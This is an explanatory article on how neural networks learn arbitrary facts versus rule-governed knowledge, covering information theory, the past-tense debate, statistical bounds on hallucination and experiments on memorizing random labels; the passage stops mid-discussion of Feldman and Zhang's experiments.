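# Arbitrary facts and rule-governed knowledge in neural networks: how each is learned, and which errors scale removes

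## Arbitrary facts, rules and the cases between them

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The language models behind chatbots have billions of them. A training procedure sets the parameters by running the network on many examples and repeatedly shifting each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Developers then check the network on test data, which are examples they held back from training.

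Some of what a network must learn in this way follows a pattern, and some does not. Knowledge is rule-governed when the correct answers follow from a pattern that is shorter than the list of answers. Addition is an example, since anyone who can add can work out 417 + 386 without having seen that sum before. An arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, cannot be worked out from other facts or from any pattern in the data, so a learner has to see it and store it. Memorization means storing information about particular training examples that does not help with new ones, and generalization means performing correctly on cases absent from the training data.

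The distinction matters in practice because developers spend heavily on making networks larger and training them longer. A wrong birthday and a wrong sum look much the same to a user, but scaling may affect the two kinds of error quite differently.

### A million birthdays and a million sums

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one day from 365 takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, so a list of a million people's birthdays takes about 8.5 million bits, or roughly a megabyte.

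A table of every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 also has a million entries. The sums run from 0 to 1,998, so each entry takes about 11 bits to write out, which makes the table longer than the list of birthdays. Yet a program of about 60 characters, or about 500 bits, can print the whole table, while no program that short can print the birthdays.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, review the two standard ways of measuring this. Entropy comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, and the entropy of a source is the average over its outcomes:

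H = Σ p · log₂(1/p)

No code can use fewer than H bits on average. With 365 equally likely days, H is the same 8.5 bits as before. Real births cluster a little by season, which lowers H slightly. But entropy describes random sources, and a fixed table of sums isn't random, so entropy doesn't explain why a table that looks long has a short description.

Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), fills that gap. It is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that is the same for every x. For the table of sums, K(x) is at most those 500 bits or so. Short programs are scarce and each prints only one output, so fewer than one list of birthdays in 2^c has a program at least c bits shorter than the plain listing. The chance that a random list of a million birthdays can be shortened by 20 bits or more is therefore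 below one in a million. Data are compressible if some description takes fewer bits than the full listing, so the sums are compressible and the birthdays almost certainly are not.

### Four things called scale

Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs to summarize the effect of scale. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes them as power-law relationships between model size, computation, data and loss. Loss is the error that training is meant to reduce, which for a language model is roughly how badly it predicts the next word. Because loss is an average over all kinds of text, including both birthdays and the last digits of sums, a falling loss alone is not enough to tell which kind of error has gone away.

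The word "scale" covers four quantities that are easily confused. Developers can add parameters, which gives the network more room to store information. They can add training data, which supplies new facts and more examples of the rules. They can add training computation alone, for instance by repeating the same data more times. And they can let a trained model use more computation when answering, usually by having it write out intermediate steps before its final answer.

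Extra parameters cannot supply a birthday that the training data never contained. Writing out the steps can help a model with a long multiplication, because a rule determines each step, but there are no steps for working out a stranger's birthday.

### Knowledge that is partly predictable

Most knowledge falls somewhere between arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, and rule-governed ones, such as sums. Li needed purely arbitrary facts to estimate the size of commercial models from what they know, and defined such a fact as a link between an entity, an attribute and a value that nobody can derive from other known facts or from regularities in language. Hardly any fact fully meets this definition. For example, a 32-bit code for the year an institution was founded can express 2³² values, but anyone who knows roughly how old institutions are will place the year between 1500 and 2025. Choosing among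 the remaining 500 or so candidates still takes about 9 bits, and no general knowledge reduces that further. Li also had to exclude questions that a rule answers, such as the systematic names of chemical elements, and questions about machine-learning researchers, whose field is too easy to guess from where they publish.

The English past tense also mixes rules with arbitrary facts, as a rule with exceptions. According to figures cited in McClelland and Patterson's *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* (2002), 86% of the thousand most common verbs form the past tense regularly, by adding -ed. McClelland and Patterson went through 181 exceptions and found families among them. "Keep", "sleep", "sweep" and "weep" all change the vowel and add a t. Twenty-eight verbs like "cut" and "hit" do not change, and all of them already end in t or d, as regular past tenses do. "Sing" and "rise"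 keep their consonants and change only the vowel. By this count, 177 of the 181 preserve some part of the regular pattern. The other four are "be", "go" and two derivatives of "go", whose past tenses are unrelated to their stems. A learner has to memorize "went" as an arbitrary fact, like a birthday, but has much less to memorize for "wept" after learning "kept" and "slept".

Memorizing an exception can be useful even when only the general pattern matters. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives the example of a penguin among birds. A learner that changes its general idea of a bird to fit the penguin will do worse on sparrows, and it can avoid this by storing the penguin as a separate case.

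How arbitrary a fact is depends on what else the learner knows. Conditional complexity, K(x|y), formalizes this as the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. Knowing a person's star sign cuts the possible birthdays from 365 to about 30, and the information needed to specify the date from 8.5 bits to about 5. Knowing their twin's birthday cuts it nearly to zero. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) accordingly call a fact systematic if the training data determine whether it is true, as with 572 < 120523, and arbitrary otherwise.

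Data may have a short description that a learner cannot find. A pseudorandom generator is a brief program that stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of digits, so the string's Kolmogorov complexity is low. But if the generator is of cryptographic quality, Finzi and colleagues explain, no observer with a realistic amount of computing time can tell its output from coin flips without the seed. For such an observer, each digit is effectively arbitrary. So a pattern makes knowledge learnable as a rule only if the learner can find it with the data and computation it has.

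### The past-tense debate

Cognitive scientists have argued over this distinction since the 1980s, using English verbs as the test case. They have debated whether the mind uses one mechanism or two to produce irregular past tenses like "went" and regular ones like "jumped".

The first evidence came from children learning the past tense. At first they use a few past-tense forms, mostly of common irregular verbs, and get them right. Later they start to say "goed" and "comed". If an experimenter shows them a man who is "ricking", they say that yesterday he "ricked", a form they cannot have heard. Eventually they use the correct irregular forms again, alongside the regular ones. Many researchers took the middle stage as a sign that children had acquired a rule.

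Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, built a small network to show that forming the past tense required no explicit rule. The network had 460 units coding the sounds of a verb's stem and another 460 coding the sounds of its past tense, with an adjustable connection from every stem unit to every past-tense unit. They trained it on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. After this addition, performance on the common irregular verbs dropped and regularized forms overtook the correct ones. With more training the correct forms recovered, much as they do in children.

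They then tested the network on 86 verbs it had never seen. For 48 of the 72 regular ones, the correct past tense was the only answer it gave with any strength. It also produced "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", but it gave "weeped" and "clinged" as well. Some answers were strange, such as "membled" for "mail". Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that orderly behavior can come from a mechanism "in which there is no explicit representation of the rule".

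In *On Language and Connectionism*, Pinker and Prince (1988) replied that the network could not represent certain words, had not mastered the English past tense, and could learn rules found in no human language. They also rejected its account of why children regularize irregular verbs. The network made these errors after its vocabulary jumped from 10 verbs to 420, a change that Rumelhart and McClelland had granted was more abrupt than what a child experiences. In the alternative that Pinker and his colleagues developed, a speaker first searches memory for an irregular form such as "went". If the search fails, a rule adds -ed, whatever the verb. Memory can also produce forms by loose analogy, which accounts for the occasional "brang".

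McClelland and Patterson later set out where the two accounts disagree:

| | Rule plus memory | Single network |
|---|---|---|
| How children acquire the regular past tense | suddenly | gradually |
| Whether a verb's sound and meaning affect its regular form | no | yes |
| Whether injury or a genetic defect can impair regular verbs selectively | yes | no |

They favored the single network on every point. McClelland was not a neutral judge, but some of the reanalyses they report are telling. Supporters of the rule had cited a boy, Adam, whose marking of regular verbs rose from 0 to 100% within three months. The 100% was based on eight observations, and the same records also support a slow rise from 24 to 44% over six months. Another case was a brain-damaged patient who produced 69% of irregular past tenses correctly but only 20% of regular ones. However, regular past tenses tend to end in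 longer consonant clusters. When researchers used verbs matched for difficulty of pronunciation to test ten patients who had shown a similar gap, the patients scored 26% on irregular verbs and 29% on regular ones.

Better networks have since weakened the engineering half of the critique. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, trained a design borrowed from machine translation on English past tenses and concluded that its performance answers many of Pinker and Prince's objections. It is less clear whether such networks inflect verbs the way people do. In *Are we there yet?* (2019), both people and networks gave irregular answers more often for invented verbs that resemble many real irregular ones. But the networks match people poorly in detail. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) cites correlations with human judgments of 0.15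 to 0.56 for regular forms and 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back after 25 years, thought it "not clear who 'won' the debate".

A model can answer regular cases correctly by applying a rule or by analogy to stored examples, so correct answers on those cases do not show that it uses a rule. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, gave the open language model GPT-J 200 invented adjectives and recorded whether it preferred a noun in -ity or in -ness. For adjectives in -able and -ish, where English is consistent, a rule-learning program and a program that compares each word with stored ones predicted GPT-J's choices equally well. Their accuracy differed only where English is inconsistent, and only slightly. For adjectives in -ous, the comparison program matched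 70% of the choices and the better version of the rule program 66%. For -ive, the gap was about as small and not statistically significant. The stronger evidence for analogy is that GPT-J's preferences shifted with the frequency of individual words even among regular forms, which would not happen if it applied the same rule to every word.

The debate was about mechanism, and it has carried over to present-day networks. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) discusses the same pair of verb forms. The calculation of how many bits must be stored holds under either mechanism, because a network that stores "went" in the same connections as "-ed" still has to store it.

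That arithmetic yields two predictions about networks. First, the storage a network needs should grow with the number of arbitrary facts it holds, but not with the number of cases a rule covers. Storing a second million birthdays takes another 8.5 million bits. Extending the addition table to numbers below 10,000 multiplies its entries by a hundred but adds only a couple of characters to the program. Second, only rules should carry over to unseen cases. A network trained on half the addition table could in principle fill in the rest, though training might never find the short program for addition. A network trained on half the birthdays should get about one in 365 of the others right.

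## Why unseen arbitrary facts cannot be inferred from training data

A network trained on half of a list of birthdays can do no better than chance on the other half. A language model could avoid such errors by not writing about people it has never come across, but Kalai and Vempala showed that ordinary training does not produce such a cautious model. They proved a lower limit on how often models trained this way hallucinate, meaning that they produce plausible but false statements.

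The paper's standard example of an arbitrary fact is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday. A learner cannot infer whether this is true from any number of posts about other people's lunches. The proof covers only arbitrary facts, not systematic ones, and assumes ideal conditions for the learner. The training texts contain no errors, each text states at most one fact and is drawn independently from an unchanging world, and the model is not asked misleading questions.

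### Estimating what the training data left out

The missing mass is the probability that the next fact drawn from the world is one the training data doesn't contain. Nobody can measure it directly, because it depends on facts nobody has collected. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate it, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The estimate is the singleton rate, the share of training samples whose fact appears exactly once. Some papers call it the monofact rate.

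The singleton rate estimates the chance that the next sample from the world will contain a fact absent from the training set. If we remove a random sample from the training set, its fact is missing from the remaining samples exactly when it was a singleton. The singleton rate is therefore the chance that a training sample is new relative to the others, and the next sample from the world is in almost the same position relative to the whole training set. The estimate works for any distribution of facts, and its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples.

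Suppose a training set consists of ten birthday notices: four about Ana, two about Ben, and one each about Carl, Dora, Emil and Fay. Four of the notices are singletons, meaning the person appears only once. Dividing four by the number of notices, rather than the number of people, gives an estimate that 40% of future notices will be about people outside the set. If Ana and Ben had accounted for five notices each, the estimate would be zero.

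### From missing facts to false statements

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often things are true. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. For a model that writes text, Kalai and Vempala group all possible statements by how likely the model is to produce them. The model is calibrated if the statements in each group are, on average, as common in real text as in its output. This definition applies to whole statements rather than single words. Older models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated word by word, but they mostly wrote gibberish and so produced few plausible falsehoods.

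In the example, about 40% of the notices in real text are about people outside the training set, so about 40% of a calibrated model's output must be statements it has not seen. The model could reduce this share very little by moving probability from unseen to seen statements within a group while still matching the group's total. The reduction is small because unseen statements vastly outnumber seen ones and none of them stands out.

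Only one of the 365 possible birthdays is right for each new person, so about 0.1 percentage points of that 40% will be correct by luck and the other 39.9 will be hallucinations.

Kalai and Vempala's general bound holds for at least 99% of training sets, whatever the learning method:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Miscalibration measures how far the model is from perfect calibration, on a scale from 0 to 1. The next term accounts for unseen statements that happen to be true, and the last accounts for sampling error. With ten notices, the sampling term is 2.2, which makes the bound uninformative, so the example only illustrates the logic. With a million samples, the sampling term is 0.007.

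The bound is also close to the strongest possible. Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated model that repeats seen facts most of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random, with a frequency set by the singleton rate. The model would be useless for writing, but its hallucination rate never exceeds the singleton rate.

Different kinds of fact should therefore produce different amounts of hallucination. If half of all posts about lunches are singletons, about half of a calibrated model's statements about lunches should be false. Few references to published articles are singletons, because most articles are listed on their authors' websites and in several indexes, so the bound doesn't explain the made-up citations that have embarrassed lawyers and researchers. Kalai and Vempala suggested limited model capacity as a possible cause.

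In pretraining, a model learns to predict a large body of text, and the result is called a base model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple argument that pretraining leads to a weak form of calibration. If the total probability of all the statements that the model rates above some threshold were too high or too low, multiplying their probabilities by some common factor would reduce the loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice test fit this. The base model was well calibrated, and it became less so after further training by reinforcement learning.

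### Writing a true statement is at least as hard as recognizing one

The 2025 paper extends the bound to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". It does so by way of a simpler task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. Half of the test statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random, and a classifier has to tell them apart. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It accepts a statement if it would produce that statement with probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

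error rate ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The term δ is the gap between how often the model produces the statements it accepts and how often they occur in the training distribution, so it measures miscalibration at a single threshold.

To prove this, suppose the classifier wrongly accepts a tenth of all possible errors. The model produces each of them with probability above 1/|E|, so they make up at least a tenth of its output. Now suppose the classifier wrongly rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of real text. Rejected statements must then also make up a tenth of the model's output, to within δ. Each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of the output. The rest are errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake can occur on only half of the test.

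For birthdays absent from the training data, no classifier can do much better than a coin flip. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem about arbitrary facts. Every question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, and the training text sometimes gives the answer and sometimes "I don't know". For at least 99% of training sets with N examples,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

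where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. This is a real improvement on the earlier bound. For birthdays, the earlier term 300 · (facts / possible falsehoods) comes to 300/364, or 0.82, which wipes out the bound unless nearly every sample is a singleton. The new term 2/364 costs about half a percentage point.

Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. With a billion training examples, the correction terms lower this bound to about 19%, before subtracting anything for miscalibration. The 20% is a share of training examples, and the error rate weights each question by how often it comes up, so Einstein's birthday counts many times. Someone who asks mainly about obscure people should expect more errors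 than the bound suggests.

One of the paper's tests produced this kind of error. DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if the date was known. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

### What the bound assumes

Kalai and Vempala's proof assumes what they call regularity, which means that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, given the training data. This assumption fails for a person who eats the same lunch in the same place every day, because a model could learn the habit and then write true statements about days that aren't in its training data. A weaker version of the bound allows some differences in likelihood, but it gets weaker still as people become more predictable.

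The proof also assumes sparsity, meaning that plausible falsehoods far outnumber facts. If the only possible answers were yes and no, a model could guess correctly half the time, and a large missing mass would cause fewer errors.

A model that isn't calibrated can avoid hallucination entirely. A model that only repeats its training texts produces no falsehoods, and neither does one that always replies "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a program that answers from a database and a calculator and abstains on everything else. The bound applies to calibrated base models, not to models that abstain, and Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable.

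But poor calibration alone does not prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Assuming sparsity and equally likely unseen facts, they prove that a model that innovates will also hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the training set grows, which left open the possibility that enough data would end hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bounds depend on the rate of innovation, not the size of the training set, so more data helps only if it makes the model innovate less.

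### Other sources of error

Arbitrary facts are one of five sources of error that Kalai and colleagues discuss. Another is a poor model, one that cannot represent a pattern or has not learned it in training. For example, a model that predicts from only the previous two words cannot correctly complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". It must get at least half of such cases wrong, however much text it is trained on.

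Computational hardness is a third source of error. A rule determines how a coded message decrypts, but no feasible amount of computation will recover the message without the key. Distribution shift, where questions differ from the training data, also causes errors. For example, few texts ask whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead, and some models answer incorrectly. Finally, real training data contain falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories, which a model may reproduce.

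A wrong sum can come from any of these except missing arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala stress that there is no statistical reason for a language model to err on systematic facts, since the training data can determine the answer even when they do not contain it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the same contrast between one-off details and recurring regularities such as grammar in the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They also point out that models rarely get some arbitrary facts wrong, such as a country's capital, because the training data repeat them so often.

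When there is no statistical reason for errors on a rule, some learner could learn the rule from the same data. A particular network may still fail to learn it, but a better design or longer training could then help.

### Simulating the bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on data whose singleton rate they controlled. They first used records from a film database, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often each record was repeated, drew 10,000 samples for each training set, and trained bigram models, which generate each entry based only on the one before it. As the singleton rate went from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

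The slope of one half is compatible with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate. But a bigram model also produces false records by joining parts of real ones at a shared entry. Some of its errors therefore come from the model being poor, and Miao and Kearns found that models with longer contexts hallucinated less.

They then trained four small language models, two each from the T5 and GPT-2 families, on invented biographies with seven attributes each. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. At lower rates, the models again hallucinated less and also learned faster.

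In one experiment, Miao and Kearns kept the original mix of facts but made the model less calibrated by repeating a random 5% of the examples ten times each in the last third of training. The smaller T5 model's hallucination rate fell by about 40%. The model had become overconfident about some facts and wrote about them more often. It had not learned more, since its accuracy when asked for particular facts ended up about where it had been before the intervention. The bound allows hallucination to fall when calibration worsens, but this method of reducing it is unreliable. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8 to 10%.

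### Too little storage for facts the model has seen

The singleton bound does not depend on the size of the network. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study the case where size is the only constraint. In their setting, the facts are random, and false statements vastly outnumber them. The model may treat everything it has not seen as false, so it only has to distinguish the facts in its training data from all other plausible statements, which it could do without error if it had enough storage.

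The model gives each statement a confidence between 0 and 1, and the usual training loss penalizes confidence in falsehoods and doubt about facts. One might expect a model short of storage to forget some facts, or to become unsure about all of them. Guo and Li prove that the best strategy is different. It gives every fact the same high confidence, gives most false statements zero, and gives the remaining fraction q of false statements exactly the same confidence as the facts. The storage this takes is

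bits per fact = log₂(1/q)

To understand the formula, suppose a random filter accepts each statement independently with probability q, so that it accepts about a fraction q of all statements. It accepts all n facts with probability qⁿ. Finding a filter that accepts them all therefore takes about (1/q)ⁿ random draws, and recording which draw succeeded takes about n · log₂(1/q) bits.

Suppose 10,000 of the 10 trillion possible 13-digit identity numbers are real. A model that uses 10 bits to store each real number will accept about one in a thousand of the false ones, or nearly 10 billion. At 20 bits, it will still accept about 9.5 million. Raising the confidence threshold does not help, because the model assigns these false numbers the same confidence as the real ones. More generally, Guo and Li show that for a fixed amount of storage, any rule for accepting or rejecting statements can accept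 fewer falsehoods only by rejecting more facts.

Trained networks come fairly close to this optimum. Guo and Li trained small transformers, the standard design for language models, to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The networks assigned some false strings as much confidence as the real ones, and they used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, came within 14 to 22% of the minimum after additional training on 10,000 identity numbers or real book numbers. All these tests trained the networks on labeled false statements as well as true ones. Language models don't ordinarily learn facts this way, so the size of the effect in ordinary writing remains uncertain.

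Still, the result provides a mechanism for Kalai and Vempala's suggestion about made-up references, and it distinguishes two errors that look the same to a user. More parameters can help when a fact was in the training data but the model had too little capacity to store it, because each additional bit per fact halves the fraction of falsehoods that pass as true. They don't help with a fact that was never in the data, since there is nothing to store.

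### Unseen statements that the data make plausible

If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model has almost no chance of writing a true one it has not seen. Under this regularity assumption, language models could almost never make scientific discoveries. The assumption suits arbitrary facts such as birthdays, but chemistry and biology do not consist only of such facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) therefore relaxes it, dividing statements into those the model has observed, arbitrary ones for which regularity still holds, and a frontier of candidates that the data make plausible but do not establish.

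A true statement from the frontier is a discovery, and a false one is a hallucination. If each frontier statement has a 50% chance of being true, the model should make one discovery for every hallucination. If the chance is 10%, it should make one for every nine. For a calibrated model, the singleton rate estimates the share of output made up of unseen statements, whether true or false, so a higher rate should mean more discoveries as well as more hallucinations.

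Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this with two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it. In the materials science task, the model had to give an exact chemical formula from a set of elements, some target properties and a description of a crystal structure with the composition hidden. The training examples came from a November 2024 snapshot of a public materials database, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 snapshot. In the genomics task, the model had to find the single edit to a 200-letter DNA sequence that would produce a specified activity in three types of human cell. For each task, they built training sets of equal size with singleton rates from 0 to 100%.

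In both fields and for both models, discoveries rose steadily with the singleton rate. This held whether a model had one attempt or sixteen. In the materials task, gpt-oss-20b made more discoveries when allowed to reason for longer, but the trend didn't change. On unseen materials from the same snapshot as the training data, hallucinations also rose, as the theory predicts. When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained on the second-stage data for three or five passes instead of one, calibration worsened at high singleton rates and the trend disappeared.

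In the materials task, a singleton is a combination of elements that appears once, such as iron and oxygen, whereas in the theory it is a single statement. A high singleton rate might therefore just mean a more varied training set. To check this, Uzunoglu and colleagues drew 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 combinations each time and changed only how evenly the examples were spread. Discoveries still increased as the singleton rate went from 0 to 40%. Variety alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the singleton rate was not the only thing that changed, because at 40% the remaining combinations had about six examples each instead of two.

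Singletons are a defect in training data, but in a field with no patterns they are also a sign of future falsehoods. Where patterns narrow the possibilities, they also show that there is more to find.

### How the singleton rate falls as data grow

Facts usually have a long tail, with very many appearing only rarely. Kalai and Vempala remark that under power-law distributions, a constant fraction of entities often appears exactly once even as datasets grow. More data can still lower the singleton rate, because that rate is a share of samples, while the constant fraction is a share of distinct entities.

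Suppose the i-th most common fact has a probability proportional to i^(−k), with k greater than 1 and no end to the list. A large training set of n samples then contains a number of distinct facts proportional to n^(1/k), and about 1/k of those facts appear once. Dividing by n gives

singleton rate ∝ n^(1/k − 1)

With k = 2, half of the distinct facts are singletons however large the training set gets, but four times as much data halves the singleton rate. With k = 1.1, the tail is much heavier, and halving the rate takes 2¹¹, or 2,048, times as much data. More data always lowers the rate under such a law, but the amount needed for a given reduction depends heavily on the shape of the tail.

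Only new samples can reduce the missing mass. A second pass through the same texts turns every singleton into a pair, but it adds no new birthdays to the data.

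## Learning a rule and its exceptions in the same network

Facts that the training data do contain raise a different problem. A network has to store them in the same parameters that hold its rules, and classical learning theory gave reasons to expect a conflict. A standard guarantee in that theory has the form

test error ≤ training error + complexity term

The complexity term grows with the model's ability to fit arbitrary labels. One measure of this ability, Rademacher complexity, is how closely the best model of a given type can match labels assigned by coin flip, on average. If such models can match any of these labels perfectly, the measure reaches its maximum of 1, and the guarantee no longer rules out any error rate. The theory therefore favored models too simple to memorize their training data.

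### Image networks trained on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that the successful image networks of the time were not simple in this sense. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images, and replaced every training label with a random one. They then trained the same networks again with the same settings. Guessing gives 10% accuracy on new images.

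| Network | Parameters | True labels, new images | Random labels, training images | Random labels, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, a network reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

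The Inception network can memorize 50,000 random labels, so the classical guarantee is not useful for predicting how well it generalizes. When trained on the true labels, it still classified almost 86% of new images correctly. Its size, design and training settings were the same in both cases, so none of them can explain on its own why it generalized only with the true labels. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* points out that the guarantee remains true but is too loose to explain the result.

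*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why training can't be limited to a small set of simple models among those the network can represent. If training reached only simple models, a network trained on random labels would have a high training error, but its training error is low.

Another candidate was regularization, which covers techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights raised the Inception network's accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain, but most of the network's ability to generalize was there without them. Regularization also did not reliably prevent memorization. The regularized ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of the random labels, although the regularized AlexNet failed to fit those of CIFAR-10.

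Zhang and colleagues also randomized only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, and their accuracy on new images declined steadily as the share of random labels grew. At intermediate shares, a network therefore learned the remaining pattern and also memorized the exceptions.

A network learns a rule and its exceptions at different speeds. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network 100 times from different starting points, each time for one pass through the data. With real images, it got many of the same examples right every time and many others wrong every time. When they replaced the images with noise, all examples were about equally difficult. In another experiment, they randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training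 set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels.

Many examples that share a pattern push the parameters in the same direction, whereas a random label pushes them only when its own example comes up. This would explain why networks learn patterns first. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, a form of regularization that switches off random units during training, can widen this difference. It slowed the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data.

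Both papers used networks that are tiny by today's standards and treated random labels as a stress test or as noise. Stopping training when held-out accuracy peaks is best if those labels are noise, but it would leave many of them unlearned if they are facts that the network should know.

### When fitting noise is harmless

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noisy data perfectly and still predicts well. Mathematicians looked for the simplest setting in which this can happen. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) found exact conditions for it in models that predict a number from a weighted sum of input features. When there are more features than training examples, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Bartlett and colleagues analyzed the set whose weights are smallest overall.

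Suppose the inputs vary widely in a few major directions and only slightly in a great many minor ones. The weights have to absorb the noise somewhere, and the smallest solution spreads it thinly over the minor directions, which matter little for new predictions. Up to constant factors, the error this adds is

σ² · (k/n + n/R)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, n is the number of training examples and k is the number of major directions. R is the effective number of minor directions, which equals their actual number if they all vary equally. With 1,000 examples, 10 major directions and 100,000 minor ones, the added error is about 2% of the noise variance. With only 2,000 minor directions, it is about 51%. Having many more parameters than examples is therefore a condition for harmless memorization here, whereas the classical view treated it as a danger.

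However, *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that benign overfitting generally fails in such regressions when the true relationship is not linear in the features. According to *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025), researchers understand benign overfitting far less well outside linear regression, even for linear classifiers.

Benign overfitting also does not explain why a network should memorize at all. Feldman and Zhang (2020) point out in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that when overfitting is benign, methods that do not fit the noise predict just as well.

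### Why a single example can be worth memorizing

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed that memorizing training examples can help a network label new ones. Photographs of birds, for example, fall into many subgroups by species, viewpoint and background, and most subgroups are rare. Many will appear exactly once in a training set. If that one example resembles nothing else in the data, the network can get its label right only by memorizing it, which also helps it label later photographs from the same subgroup.

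For Feldman, a network has memorized a label if it gets the label right when the example is in the training set and probably would not otherwise:

memorization = P(correct | trained with the example) − P(correct | trained without it)

Memorization in this sense can help with new cases, unlike storing a stranger's birthday.

The difficulty is that some singletons are useless. One may come from a subgroup that makes up about 1/n of all cases, where n is the size of the training set, and so will probably matter again. Another may be a freak that never recurs. A learner that has seen one example of each cannot tell them apart, so to benefit from the first it must memorize both. Feldman proves that

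expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ · (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subgroup, given that exactly one of the n training examples came from it.

Feldman calculates this excess error for n = 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subgroups, where the frequency of the i-th most common subgroup is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then singletons, meaning the only training examples from their subgroups, and τ₁, the expected frequency of a subgroup seen once, is about 0.47/n. If there are ten equally common labels, a model that guesses on singletons gets nine in ten of them wrong. Its error is therefore about 7 percentage points (0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9) above the minimum of roughly 15%.

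The same reasoning can justify memorizing a wrong label. The learner does best to accept a singleton's label as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. This doesn't justify memorizing a wrong label in a well-represented subgroup, where the other examples reveal the mistake.

Testing the theory directly would take millions of training runs, because a network would have to be retrained many times without each training image in turn. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, using a random 70% of the training images for each network. For every image, they could then compare the networks trained on it with the rest. The same comparison gave them the influence of each training image on each test image, meaning how much training on the first changes the chance of classifying the second correctly.

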